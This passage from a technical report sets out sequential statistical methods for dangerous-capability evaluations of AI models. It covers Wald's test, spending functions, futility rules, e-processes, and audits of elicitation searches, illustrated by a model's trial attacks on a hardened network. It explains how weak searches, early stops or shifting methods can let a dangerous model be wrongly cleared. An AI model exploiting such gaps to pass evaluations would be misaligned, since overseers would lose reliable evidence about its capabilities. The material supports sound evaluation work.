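| Fixed plan | 181 | 322 |
| Wald's test, average | 173 | 388 |
| Wald's test, 99th percentile | 660 | 1,502 |
| Kiefer–Weiss test, average | 134 | 246 |
| Kiefer–Weiss test, maximum | 302 | 465 |

The 99th percentile of the number of trials in Wald's test reaches three to five times the size of the fixed plan, which Novikov and colleagues call "catastrophic". Their alternative always stops by a known maximum number of trials. It also needs only about half as many trials as a fixed plan when the two error limits are about equal and the true rate is one of the two chosen rates. It is harder to use because a computer has to search for the boundaries, but they have published code that does this.

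Some models will probably fall in the gap, since a developer's successive models may pass through it as they improve. Evaluations of these models take the longest, and the extra trials achieve little. Novikov and colleagues note that at the success rate where the test takes longest, it is no more useful than flipping a coin.

### Stopping at the largest budget

Money and time are limited, so the evaluator has to set a maximum number of trials and decide what happens if the score hasn't reached a boundary by then. This is called truncation. The plan in the last section allowed at most 300 trials. An evaluation still undecided at that point must have between five and eight successes, since any other count would already have ended it.

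Wald's own solution was to choose whichever hypothesis the results favour. *Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy* (2007) uses this rule and explains why it can raise both error probabilities. Some tests that would have reached the correct boundary are on the wrong side of zero when the budget runs out, so the rule gives the wrong verdict. In the running example, the rule gives "absent" for seven or fewer successes and "present" for eight. This raises the miss probability to 1.6%, well over the limit.

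The evaluator can avoid this by requiring stronger evidence for "absent" at the end. The table compares three rules, all using Wald's original boundaries up to trial 300.

| Rule for undecided evaluations at trial 300 | Miss probability at 5% | False-alarm probability at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| "Absent" for up to 7 successes, otherwise "present" | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| "Absent" for 5 successes, otherwise "present" | 0.99% | 9.6% |
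| "Inconclusive" | 0.93% | 5.9% |

The second rule meets both limits and always gives a verdict. It does so by spending the false-alarm allowance that Wald's boundaries left unused. It is a good choice for the running example, because its average length is also below that of the fixed plan throughout:

| True success rate | Fixed plan | Wald's test, no maximum | Wald's test, maximum 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
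| 0% | 229 | 110 | 110 |
| 1% | 229 | 166 | 161 |
| 2% | 229 | 208 | 177 |
| 5% | 229 | 68 | 67 |

A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardened network costs $168. At that price per trial, the average saving is about $11,000 for a model at 1% and $27,000 for one at 5%. But the evaluator has to budget for 300 trials, 71 more than the fixed plan, in case the results stay inconclusive.

The third rule suits an evaluator who would rather report an inconclusive result than force a verdict. About 7% of evaluations would be inconclusive at a 1% success rate, 22% at 2%, and 1% at 5%. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) took this approach to comparing robot control systems, where people have to reset the equipment between trials and evaluators often run only 10 to 60 trials. Their test gives no verdict if the evidence is still weak after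 a preset maximum number of trials. They designed the boundaries around that maximum from the start, and the test needed up to 40% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

Truncating the test does not make up for a budget that is too small. With fewer than 110 trials, Wald's test in the running example can end in "present" but cannot reach the boundary for "absent". An evaluator who declares the capability absent anyway, because the money has run out and no trial has succeeded, no longer keeps to the test's error limits.

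### Negative findings that stopped too soon

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi judged several widely cited negative findings to be underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The sample size an evaluation needs depends on the threshold, so the problem is drawing a strong claim from a small sample.

In the running example, ten straight failures bring the score only to −0.41, less than a tenth of the way to the lower boundary. With a 1% limit on misses, they can rule out only success rates of about 37% or higher. That might be enough for a threat with a very high danger threshold, but not for one with a threshold of 5%.

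Low power is also common in tests that compare models. Kaur found that none of eight published safety test suites had more than a 60% chance of detecting a fall in a model's rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. However, detecting such a fall is harder than showing that one model's rate is below a limit.

An evaluator who had planned a sequential test would treat ten failures as an unfinished evaluation. They would run more trials with the same model, task and elicitation method until the score reached a boundary or the budget ran out.

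### The cost of waiting for each result

Wald's test saves trials but can take much longer than a fixed plan. An evaluator with enough computers can run all 229 trials of the fixed plan at once and have results in a few days. Testing after every trial means waiting for each run to finish before starting the next. Successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardened network took a median of 15.4 hours, so 161 runs of that length, one after another, would take more than three months.

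As a compromise, the evaluator can run trials in batches and check the score after each batch. The simpler boundaries of −4.61 and +2.30 still guarantee both error limits, because the argument behind them depends only on the score when the evaluator stops. The evaluator loses some efficiency, since the score may cross a boundary in the middle of a batch and make the remaining trials unnecessary.

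Running trials in batches can also bias the test. Successful runs often finish sooner than failures, which may continue until the token budget runs out. If the evaluator updates the score as runs finish, the early results will contain too many successes, and a harmless model may be flagged because its failures are still running. The evaluator should wait for the whole batch to finish or enter the results in the order the runs started.

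## Stopping at planned looks: alpha-spending and futility boundaries

Wald's test limits the probability of a wrong verdict even if the evaluator checks the results after every trial. An evaluator who runs trials in batches can stop only between batches, so the test is stricter than the evaluation needs. In a group sequential design, the evaluator plans a small number of looks at the data and calculates the probability of error at those looks alone. Most practical advice on these designs comes from medicine.

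### Running trials in batches

Suppose the evaluator in the running example has 40 machines and plans up to six batches of 40 trials, with a look after each batch. The evaluation would run at most 240 trials, 11 more than the fixed plan. At 15.4 hours a trial, six batches would take just under four days, while Wald's test would take more than three months on average at the acceptable rate. The fixed plan would finish within a day but would need 229 machines.

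Analyzing results in batches also helps when scoring is slow. *Early Stopping* points out that results may arrive long after a trial starts, and that the analysis may be too laborious to repeat after every trial. Evaluators face both problems when experts have to read long transcripts before scoring a run.

In its 2019 guidance on adaptive trials, the FDA estimates that a single look halfway through a trial, with a commonly used strict boundary, reduces the trial's average size by about 15% if the drug works as well as the researchers hoped.

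### Pocock's boundary and O'Brien and Fleming's

Both classic designs measure evidence by a z-score, the number of standard errors between the observed result and the null hypothesis. The investigator rejects the null if the z-score passes a boundary at any look. Many sets of boundaries keep the overall error rate at the chosen level, but they differ in how much of that error they allow at early looks.

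Pocock used the same boundary, c, at every look. O'Brien and Fleming used c/√t, where t is the fraction of the planned data collected so far and c is a different constant. With a quarter of the data collected, their boundary is twice as high as at the end. In each design, the investigator chooses c so that the probability of ever crossing the boundary when the null is true equals the permitted error rate.

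*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares the designs for five equally spaced looks and an overall two-sided error rate of 5%. Pocock's boundary requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's requires a p-value below roughly five in a million at the first look and about 0.04 at the last, close to the ordinary 0.05. A simpler convention, named after Richard Peto, requires a p-value below 0.001 at each early look and below 0.05 at the last.

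A Pocock boundary makes early stopping more likely than an O'Brien–Fleming boundary does, but it requires a larger sample if the evaluation runs to the end. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* illustrates this with a reanalysis of a trial of treatments for multiple myeloma. The Pocock version needed 838 patients and the O'Brien–Fleming version 702. The Pocock version would have stopped the trial at the second look as unlikely to succeed, while the O'Brien–Fleming version would have continued.

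### Spending functions

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's original designs fix the number and spacing of the looks in advance. Lan and DeMets instead fixed the rate at which the investigator uses up the permitted error. A spending function, α(t), gives the total error probability that the investigator may have spent by the time a fraction t of the maximum number of trials is complete. It starts at zero and rises to α, the overall limit. Two functions are standard:

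Pocock-type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming-type: α(t) = 2 × (1 − Φ(z / √t))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value it exceeds with probability α/2. A copied O'Brien–Fleming formula is worth checking at t = 1, where it should give α. Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, print it with the value exceeded with probability α instead of α/2, so the function reaches 2α, twice the intended error.

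At each look, the evaluator takes the total error the spending function allows by that point, subtracts the error used at earlier looks, and sets the boundary so that the probability of reaching this look and crossing the boundary is no more than the remainder. The calculation uses only the past and present looks, so the evaluator doesn't need to know when the next one will be. If only 30 machines are free for the third batch, the evaluator looks after 110 trials instead of 120 and puts t = 110/240 into the function.

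The evaluator must still fix the maximum number of trials beforehand, since t is a fraction of it. The timing of the looks must also be independent of the results. According to the FDA, bringing the next look forward because the last result was close to the boundary can raise the error rate. The agency advises investigators to set a target number of looks and an approximate schedule, and to say in advance what could change them, such as slow recruitment. An AI evaluator could legitimately change the schedule because of a shortage of machines, but not because of a promising score.

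### Results from vision-language models

Arviv and colleagues tested Pocock spending on stored results from 206 models that answer questions about images. They used gsDesign, a software package for clinical trials, and checked the results after every additional 100 examples. Stopping once the 95% confidence interval for a model's score had narrowed to ±2.5 points required 20% of the benchmark's examples. Narrowing it to ±2 points required about 30%, and ±1.5 points required about half.

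They also compared 1,000 pairs of leading models. If the scores differed by more than two points, the sequential test usually saved at least 60% of the examples. If the scores differed by less than 1.2 points, the test typically used the whole benchmark without separating the models. Overall, it distinguished 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples.

These savings don't carry over directly to a dangerous capability evaluation. Arviv and colleagues measured average scores over thousands of cheap questions, while an evaluator of dangerous capabilities may have a few dozen expensive trials and almost no successes. Their method also assumes an approximately normal test statistic, which is reasonable for their large samples but fails when successes are rare.

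### Why normal formulas fail near zero

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) says that group sequential tests typically treat the statistics at successive looks as jointly normal, with correlations that depend only on how much of the data has arrived. Stallard and colleagues apply this approximation to a trial with a success-or-failure outcome and looks after 25, 50, 75 and 100 patients. The reference success rate in their example is 50%, so even the first look should contain about a dozen successes. But a model with a 1% success rate averages only 0.4 successes in 40 trials, and the distribution of that count is far from normal.

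The error can be large. Suppose the evaluator limits false alarms to 10% and uses an O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function. At the first look, after 40 trials, the function allows a false-alarm probability of only 0.0056%, which corresponds to a z-score of about 3.9. Three successes give a z-score of 4.1 under the normal formula, so the evaluator declares the capability present. But a harmless model with a 1% success rate gets three or more successes in 40 trials 0.75% of the time, more than a hundred times as often as the function allows.

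Clean sheets (sets of trials with no successes) cause a different problem. Many programs estimate the standard error from the data, and with no successes the estimate is zero, which makes the z-score infinite. A program that doesn't handle this case may declare the capability absent after the first batch, although a model at the 5% danger threshold has a 12.9% chance of a clean sheet at that point. Calculating the standard error at the threshold avoids the infinite score but makes the test too strict. For 120 clean trials, the normal approximation gives a probability of 0.60% at the threshold, while the exact probability is 0.21%.

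Evaluators can avoid the approximation by calculating exact binomial probabilities, as they would for Wald's test, but one batch at a time. The spending function still determines how much error each look may use, although the method of finding the boundary changes.

### The "absent" boundary in the running example

The evaluator takes "the capability is present" as the null hypothesis and spends the 1% miss probability over the six looks. The table compares the cumulative miss probability that each spending function allows with the probability that a model at the 5% danger threshold has had no successes so far.

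| Trials so far | Clean-sheet probability at 5% | Pocock-type: misses allowed so far | O'Brien–Fleming-type: misses allowed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.9% | 0.25% | less than 0.0001% |
| 80 | 1.65% | 0.45% | 0.0008% |
| 120 | 0.21% | 0.62% | 0.027% |
| 160 | 0.027% | 0.76% | 0.16% |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 0.89% | 0.48% |
| 240 | 0.0005% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

An evaluation with no successes so far can stop once the probability of that result is no more than the amount allowed. This happens at 120 trials with Pocock-type spending and at 160 with O'Brien–Fleming-type spending. Wald's test would stop at 110, but only if the evaluator checked after every trial.

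For a model that has succeeded at least once, the evaluator must account for the error already spent. With Pocock-type spending, the look at 120 trials uses 0.21%. The function allows 0.76% in total by 160 trials, which leaves 0.55%. An evaluation that reaches this look with exactly one success must have had that success in the first 120 trials, because with none by then it would have stopped. A model at the danger threshold produces this result 0.17% of the time, so one success still permits a verdict of "absent". Allowing two successes would add another 0.90%, which exceeds the remaining error.

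Success counts are whole numbers, so the evaluator can rarely spend the exact amount allowed. Any amount left over at one look can be spent at the next. Continuing to trial 240 gives a total miss probability of 0.95% with Pocock-type spending and 0.73% with O'Brien–Fleming-type.

### Adding a "present" boundary

The evaluator also has a 10% allowance for false alarms. Spending it with the O'Brien–Fleming-type function produces a very simple rule, which is to declare the capability present at five successes, whichever look it is. Here is the complete plan:

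| Trials so far | "Absent", Pocock-type | "Absent", O'Brien–Fleming-type | "Present", either plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | – | – | 5 or more |
| 80 | – | – | 5 or more |
| 120 | 0 | – | 5 or more |
| 160 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 5 or more |
| 200 | 2 or fewer | 2 or fewer | 5 or more |
| 240 | 4 or fewer | 4 or fewer | 5 or more |

Any other count means running another batch. At trial 240 every count leads to a verdict, so the evaluation cannot end without one.

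The early "present" looks do not raise the false-alarm probability, because a model with five successes after 80 trials would still have at least five after 240 and get the same verdict. A model with a 1% success rate reaches five successes within 240 trials 9.5% of the time, within the 10% limit. *Exact sequential single-arm trial design with curtailment for binary endpoint* (Inao and Yokota, 2023) proposes the same kind of rule for trials in rare cancers, with a fixed number of responses as the boundary and a check after every patient. In the paper's simulations, the design had a smaller maximum sample size than an exact fixed plan and about the same average sample size as designs using spending functions.

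An evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the fifth success arrives, but has to wait for the whole batch to finish before giving a verdict of "absent". Successes that finish sooner than failures cause no bias here, because the order of the results doesn't affect whether 240 trials contain five successes.

Some runs may still be in progress when the evaluator stops. The same thing happens in clinical trials when patients' results arrive after the decision to end the trial. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2025), a draft guideline written by an international council of regulators and drug companies, calls for two analyses, one of the data available at the time of the decision and one of all the data that eventually came in. An evaluator who lets the remaining runs finish can do the same.

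The next table gives the average number of trials for each plan.

| True success rate | Fixed plan | Pocock-type | O'Brien–Fleming-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 229 | 120 | 160 |
| 1% | 229 | 175 | 202 |
| 2% | 229 | 190 | 201 |
| 5% | 229 | 119 | 119 |

These averages assume that the evaluator stops only at the looks. Both plans use more trials than Wald's test with a maximum of 300, which averages 161 at a 1% success rate and 67 at 5%. In return, the evaluator waits for at most six rounds of results and never needs more than 240 trials.

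### Choosing a shape when misses are costly

Investigators can use spending functions with different shapes for different errors. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine, hydroxychloroquine and lopinavir/ritonavir used a Pocock-type function to monitor serious side effects and an O'Brien–Fleming-type function to monitor benefit. With looks at 25%, 50% and 75% of the data, the boundaries for harm were z-scores of 2.37, 2.37 and 2.36, and those for benefit were 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36. The researchers would therefore act on moderate early evidence of harm but required very strong early evidence of benefit.

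For AI evaluations in which a miss is the worse error, the equivalent is O'Brien–Fleming-type spending for "absent" and Pocock-type for "present". The case for the strict "absent" boundary is good. A run of 120 trials with no successes is 141 times as likely at the acceptable rate as at the danger threshold, and a run of 160 with none is 734 times as likely. By the loss-ratio rule, with even prior odds, stopping at 120 to declare "absent" makes sense only if a miss is at most 141 times as bad as a false alarm. The stricter boundary adds about 27 trials on average for a model at the acceptable rate, or $4,500 at $168 a trial, and none for a model at the danger threshold.

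The case for Pocock-type spending on "present" is weaker in this example. It would allow a verdict of "present" after three successes in the first 40 trials, which a model at the danger threshold achieves 32% of the time. Such a model reaches five successes that soon only 5% of the time. But the early looks would use up so much of the allowance that the final look would require six successes, so an evaluation that ended with exactly five would be inconclusive. Pocock-type spending is worth considering if an early warning would let the developer start work on safeguards sooner. Otherwise the five-success rule is better because it is simpler and always gives a verdict.

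The last look deserves more attention than the shape of the spending function. Four successes in 240 trials give an "absent" verdict under either function, yet that result is only 27 times as likely at the acceptable rate as at the danger threshold. An evaluator who starts from even odds and considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm should not accept that verdict. The spending function limits how often the whole procedure misses a dangerous model, but it doesn't ensure that every "absent" verdict rests on equally strong evidence.

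Such an evaluator could report exactly four successes at trial 240 as inconclusive. The miss probability would fall to 0.58% with Pocock-type spending or 0.33% with O'Brien–Fleming-type, and about a tenth of evaluations at a 1% success rate would end without a verdict. With this change, the Pocock-type "absent" boundary is identical to that of the simpler version of Wald's test checked at the same six looks.

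### Stopping for futility

An evaluator can also stop early by using a futility boundary, which ends sampling when the claim being tested is unlikely to be established with the remaining budget. Arviv and colleagues included such a rule when they simulated a company that would replace a model only for an improvement of at least two points. Evaluations stopped once that improvement was established or looked unlikely, and used 63% of the examples on average.

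An evaluator can set the boundary using conditional power, which is the probability that the final result will support the claim, given the results so far and an assumed success rate for the remaining trials. To avoid assuming a single rate, the evaluator can use predictive probability, which starts with a prior distribution over possible rates, updates it with the results so far, and averages the conditional power over the updated distribution.

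The assumption can matter more than the data. Suppose the null hypothesis is "absent", so the evaluator is trying to establish "present", and the first 80 trials contain no successes. The table shows the chance of reaching five successes if the evaluation runs to trial 240.

| Assumption about the success rate | Chance of five successes by trial 240 |
|---|---|
| 0%, as observed so far | 0% |
| 1%, the acceptable rate | 2.3% |
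| 5%, the danger threshold | 91% |
| 1% and 5% equally likely before testing | 5.4% |
| Every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before testing | 13% |

If the plan is to stop when the chance falls below 10%, the evaluator stops under three of these assumptions and continues under the other two. The FDA considers the choice of scale for a stopping rule relatively unimportant, provided the investigator has worked out the design's error rates. For an AI evaluation, this means calculating how often the futility rule would stop testing a model whose capability is at the danger threshold.

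### What a futility stop says about the capability

When the null is "absent", a futility stop means that the evaluator is unlikely to find enough evidence of danger. This is not evidence of absence, so the correct verdict is "inconclusive". An evaluator who projects the observed rate forward would stop after a first batch with no successes, because at a rate of zero the model would never reach five. But a model at the danger threshold has a 12.9% chance of producing such a batch. Reporting these stops as "absent" would therefore give a miss probability of at least 12.9%, thirteen times the limit.

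A futility boundary can support a verdict of "absent" if the evaluator designs it to limit misses. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes the usual method, beta-spending. Beta is the probability of a type II error, which is a miss when the null is "absent". The evaluator spends beta over the looks just as it spends alpha. In the running example, a beta-spending boundary that limits misses to 1% at the danger threshold is the same as the earlier "absent" boundary.

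Copying a conventional limit on beta from medicine would undo this protection. A clinical trial with 90% power allows a beta of 10%. With that limit and Pocock-type spending, the evaluation would end after only 80 trials if the model had no successes, and the procedure as a whole could miss up to 10% of models at the danger threshold.

When the null is "present", the evaluator is trying to establish "absent", and a futility stop means that the evaluator cannot certify absence with the budget left. Suppose the budget covers only 120 trials, with a single look at the end. The 1% limit on misses then requires zero successes, so after the first success the evaluator may as well stop. That success doesn't show that the capability is present, because a harmless model with a 1% success rate has a 70% chance of at least one success in 120 trials. Calling every such stop "present" would therefore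 raise far too many false alarms. The evaluator can report only that the model failed to qualify as safe, and the developer can then pay for a larger evaluation or treat the model as dangerous.

In the full 240-trial plan, the fifth success both rules out a verdict of "absent" and provides enough evidence for "present" within the 10% limit on false alarms. Before the plan is complete, these two outcomes can differ. After four successes in the first 80 trials, a model at the acceptable rate has a 20% chance of having no more successes in the remaining 160. An evaluator short of money might reasonably stop there, but would have no verdict to report.

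### Stopping early because the verdict is nearly certain

Conditional power can also justify an early verdict if the evaluator calculates it at the least favourable success rate. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) cites a result that Lan and colleagues proved in 1982. Suppose an investigator stops and rejects the null as soon as the probability that the final test will reject it, calculated as if the null were true, reaches some level γ. The type I error rate is then at most the final test's own rate divided by γ, however many looks there are.

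With "present" as the null, the evaluator in the running example declares the capability absent if the model succeeds in four or fewer of 240 trials. With no earlier looks, this test would miss 0.66% of models at the danger threshold. The evaluator can therefore set γ at 66% and keep the miss rate just under 1%. A run with no successes reaches γ at trial 164, when even a model with a 5% success rate would have about a 67% chance of finishing with four or fewer successes.

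This is slower than Pocock-type spending, but it lets the evaluator look at any time, even in response to the results so far. The evaluator still has to fix the maximum number of trials and the final test in advance. If the look times are also known in advance, an exact calculation gives a less demanding boundary.

### Binding and non-binding rules

A binding futility rule obliges the investigator to stop when the results cross the boundary, whereas the investigator may override a non-binding rule. Stopping for futility ends some evaluations that would otherwise have gone on to a type I error, so an investigator with a binding rule can relax the main boundary a little. If the investigator then continues past the futility boundary, the guarantee on the type I error rate no longer holds.

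The plans in the running example are non-binding, because the calculation for each boundary ignores the other. With "absent" as the null and Pocock-type spending for "absent", the false-alarm probability is 8.9% if the evaluator always stops at the "absent" boundary. If the evaluator ignores that boundary and continues to trial 240, the probability rises to 9.5%, which is still within the limit. Continuing also doesn't raise the miss probability, as long as the "absent" boundaries at later looks stay the same. A binding rule would let the evaluator use the difference of about half a percentage point to loosen the "present" boundary slightly.

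That gain is rarely worth the loss of flexibility. The 2019 FDA guidance allows both kinds of rule but warns that if a trial continues past a binding futility boundary, the agency will probably treat it as having failed, whatever the final result. The E20 draft generally recommends non-binding rules, since the decision to stop often depends on information that the main outcome doesn't capture. AI evaluators might similarly want to continue if they learn halfway through that a tool was unreliable, or see in the transcripts that the model repeatedly came close to succeeding.

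## Changing prompts, tasks or sample size during the evaluation

Evaluators rarely know at the start which prompts and tools will elicit a capability from a model. They try one approach, read the transcripts and try another, and they may also add tasks or run more trials. An adaptive design allows such changes in response to the results. The plans in the last two sections are less flexible, because their error calculations assume a constant success rate and planned looks also require a fixed maximum number of trials.

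### Which changes break a fixed plan

Suppose the 229-trial plan ends with five successes, one too many for a verdict of "absent". The developer asks for 40 more trials, and the evaluator agrees to clear the model if none of them succeeds. This raises the miss probability from 0.97% to 1.18%, which is over the limit, and every further extension would raise the probability again.

Picking the best of several elicitation methods raises the false-alarm probability. Suppose the evaluator tries ten methods for 24 trials each and declares the capability present if any method succeeds twice. Two successes in 24 trials would be enough in Wald's test of a single method. But if a harmless model has a 1% success rate with every method, at least one method will succeed twice about 21% of the time, which exceeds the 10% limit.

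The evaluator can avoid this by counting the successes from all methods together. If no method has a success rate above 1%, five successes in 240 trials are as unlikely as before, however often the evaluator switches. But the limit on misses no longer holds when the evaluator switches methods. Suppose one method out of four has a 5% success rate, the other three never work, and each gets 60 trials. An evaluator following the 240-trial plan will then conclude that the capability is absent at least 82% of the time.

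The procedures below let the evaluator add trials and change methods without exceeding the false-alarm limit. They cannot make up for using most of the trials on prompts that don't work.

### Betting against a hypothesis

An e-process is easiest to understand as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the null were true. If the gambler ends up with a large sum, that is evidence that the null is false. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) develops the theory at length.

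In the running example, the gambler first bets against "absent", the hypothesis that the success rate is at most 1%. At exactly 1%, a fair bet on success pays 100 times the stake. The gambler stakes 4.04% of the money on each trial. A failure loses the stake and leaves about 96% of the money, while a success leaves five times as much as before. The average multiplier at a 1% success rate is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1

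At lower success rates, the expected multiplier on the gambler's money is below 1, so the gambler loses on average. The evaluator rejects the null when the money reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. If α is 10%, the threshold is $10.

These multipliers are the likelihood ratio from Wald's test, and $10 is its simpler upper boundary. What betting adds is the freedom to change the stake. The gambler can multiply the money on each trial by

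1 + λ(X − 0.01)

where X is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is any number from 0 to 100 chosen before the result is known. The bet above has λ = 4.04, and λ = 0 means sitting out the trial.

To support a verdict of "absent", the gambler bets on failures, against the hypothesis that the rate is at least 5%. Wald's rule multiplies the gambler's money by 1.042 after each failure and by 0.2 after each success. With a 1% limit on misses, the target is $100, which takes 112 failures in a row. A gambler who stakes everything on every failure reaches $100 in 90, but loses all the money if the model succeeds even once, which even a harmless model probably will.

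*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) points out that a running product of e-values is an e-process if each factor is a fair bet given everything that came before, but that a series of separate e-values generally is not. An evaluator who computes a fresh e-value from all the data at each look may therefore lose the guarantee.

### Why stopping at any time is safe

Ville's inequality states that if the null hypothesis is true, an e-process has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The proof is short, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) follows the same route:

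1. Let the gambler stop on reaching 1/α, or after N trials if that never happens. No bet has a positive expected gain, whatever has happened so far, so the expected final sum is at most the starting $1.
2. Let P be the probability of reaching 1/α within N trials. The gambler then finishes with at least 1/α, and otherwise with at least zero, so the expected final sum is at least P × 1/α.
3. Therefore P/α is at most 1, and P is at most α. This is true for every N, so it is true however long the evaluation runs.

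If the money has a probability of at most α of ever reaching the target, the evaluator can stop for any reason, such as a deadline, a budget cut or a promising result.

The drawback is that some of the error allowance goes unused. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* shows that the 1/α boundary is stricter than necessary when the number of trials is finite. In the running example, the false-alarm probability is only about 6%.

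*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) proves that the guarantee holds when an investigator uses the whole history to choose where to sample next, provided the choice doesn't depend on the result of the observation being chosen. For an AI evaluator, this means recording the task, method and stake before each run and counting every run that starts. Dropping a run halfway because it looks like a failure, or changing the scoring after reading a transcript, would break the guarantee.

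### A confidence sequence for the running example

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible success rates after a fixed number of trials, while a confidence sequence gives a range after every trial, and its stated confidence applies to all the ranges at once. To build one, the evaluator imagines a separate gambler for each candidate rate q, who starts with $1 and bets that the true rate is lower than q. The 99% confidence sequence contains every q whose gambler has not yet reached $100. By Ville's inequality, the gambler whose q is the true rate has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, so the sequence has at most a 1% chance of ever excluding the true rate.

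The best stake depends on the true rate, which nobody knows. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, faced this problem when they set out to certify a language model's most common answer, and they split the money among several stakes. The evaluator can do the same by spreading it evenly over all success rates between 0 and q. After x successes in n trials, the gambler betting against q then has

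P(at least x + 1 successes in n + 1 trials) / (q × (n + 1) × P(exactly x successes in n trials))

with both probabilities calculated at success rate q. The table shows how many trials it takes to rule out success rates of 5% or more with a 1% limit on misses.

| Successes | Single look at a size fixed in advance | Wald's test, simpler boundaries | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 112 | 126 |
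| 1 | 130 | 152 | 176 |
| 2 | 165 | 192 | 218 |

The confidence sequence takes 14 to 26 more trials than Wald's test, which adds about $2,400 to $4,400 at $168 per trial, but it gives the evaluator a valid upper limit at every point. This limit is about 10% after 60 clean trials, 5% after 126 and 1% after 644. If the money runs out after 60 clean trials, the evaluator can't declare the capability absent but can still report the 10% limit. Readers who prefer a different danger threshold can compare theirs with the same limit.

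### Searching for an elicitation method that works

When an evaluation uses several elicitation methods, "present" means that at least one has a success rate at or above the danger threshold. The gambler can bet against "absent" on all of them from a single pot of money. If no method exceeds 1%, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the evaluator may switch methods after any trial, drop those that keep failing, and continue for as long as the budget lasts. *A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) covers the related problem of deciding when one option has proved better than the rest.

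A long search uses up the gambler's money. After 100 failures with weak prompts, the gambler has less than two cents left and would need four successes in a row to reach $10. Zhou and colleagues reduce this loss by dividing the starting money among bets that begin at different times. If the gambler had set aside 20 cents for a bet starting at trial 101, three successes in a row would be enough.

Betting that a capability is absent is harder, because a gambler who bets on failures can win by choosing useless prompts. After 112 failures with a prompt that never works, the gambler has $100, but the evaluator has learned only that this prompt has a success rate below 5%, and another prompt might succeed every time.

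### The model's null and the auditor's null

Zhou and colleagues deal with this difference by testing two null hypotheses at once. Their auditor looks for a failure mode, which is a group of inputs on which an AI system's average score falls below a target. To exclude isolated mistakes, they count only groups that make up at least a chosen share of all inputs.

The null hypothesis about the model is that no failure mode exists. The null hypothesis about the auditor is that their search will find one by trial m and from then on test only groups below the target. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a "failure mode" becomes an elicitation method that succeeds at or above the danger threshold. The minimum share does not carry over well, because an attacker can reuse a rare prompt once it is known to work. The evaluator should instead decide which methods count based on the skill, time and money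 an attacker might have.

| | Model's null | Auditor's null |
|---|---|---|
| In the running example | No method has a success rate above 1% | By trial m, the search has settled on methods with a success rate of at least 5% |
| The gambler bets on | Successes, from the first trial | Failures, from trial m |
| The evaluator rejects it at | $10 | $100 |
| Verdict | Present | The model has passed this search |

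The two nulls can't both be true, so the evaluator can test them side by side without a correction for multiple tests.

The bets against the auditor's null start late because two searches can have identical results up to trial m − 1, after which one finds an effective method and the other never does. No test can distinguish them before trial m. Zhou and colleagues prove that a test with a 1% error limit therefore has at most a 1% chance of passing a model before trial m, even if the model deserves to pass. If m is 100 in the running example, a verdict of "passed" takes at least 211 trials.

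### When passing the search supports a wider claim

Rejecting the auditor's null does not show that no effective method exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two conclusions coincide as m grows without limit if the search is asymptotically consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the average score of the selected groups eventually settles below the target. They note that, with a fixed collection of inputs, an auditor can achieve this consistency by sampling at random and training a model to predict where the system does badly.

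An evaluator of dangerous capabilities will struggle to meet this condition because there is no complete list of prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods to sample from. The theorem also applies to an unlimited search, so it gives no miss probability for 100 or 1,000 trials. The 1% limit covers only the case in which the evaluator passes the model even though the search has settled on an effective method. It does not cover effective methods that the evaluator never tried.

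Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that when auditors invent their own test cases, passing means only that the auditor found no failure mode among the kinds of cases they tend to generate. This applies to most red-teaming of dangerous capabilities, since the testers write the prompts themselves. A success is still solid evidence that the capability is present, because others can rerun the prompt that produced it. A verdict of "absent" should include a description of the search, such as "120 hours of prompting by this team found no method with a success rate of 5% or more."

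### How well the search performed in experiments

Zhou and colleagues first tested their approach on 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. The target was 85% accuracy. In the flawed versions, accuracy in chemistry fell to between 25% and 40% in the worst case and between 60% and 77% in the mildest, compared with at least 92% in the sound version. They ran 100 audits per setting, each with up to 250 questions and a 5% error limit.

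The adaptive auditor retrained a small neural network after each answer to predict which questions the system would fail, then concentrated on those. It found the most failures when the gambler both adjusted the bets to the results so far and spread the money over different starting times. An auditor told in advance where the weakness lay needed only 15 to 25 questions. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan did much worse and often passed flawed systems. No method reported a failure in the sound version, but the better searches needed more questions to pass it because they kept finding its weakest areas.

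The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 answers to check. The system's answers matched the experts' labels 88% of the time overall, but the match rate ranged from 58% to 100% by category, and 11 categories were below the target of 83%. The adaptive auditor was not given the system's accuracy by category, but it came to sample the weak categories more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). The results were similar for a classifier of bird photographs that was least accurate on 18 black species.

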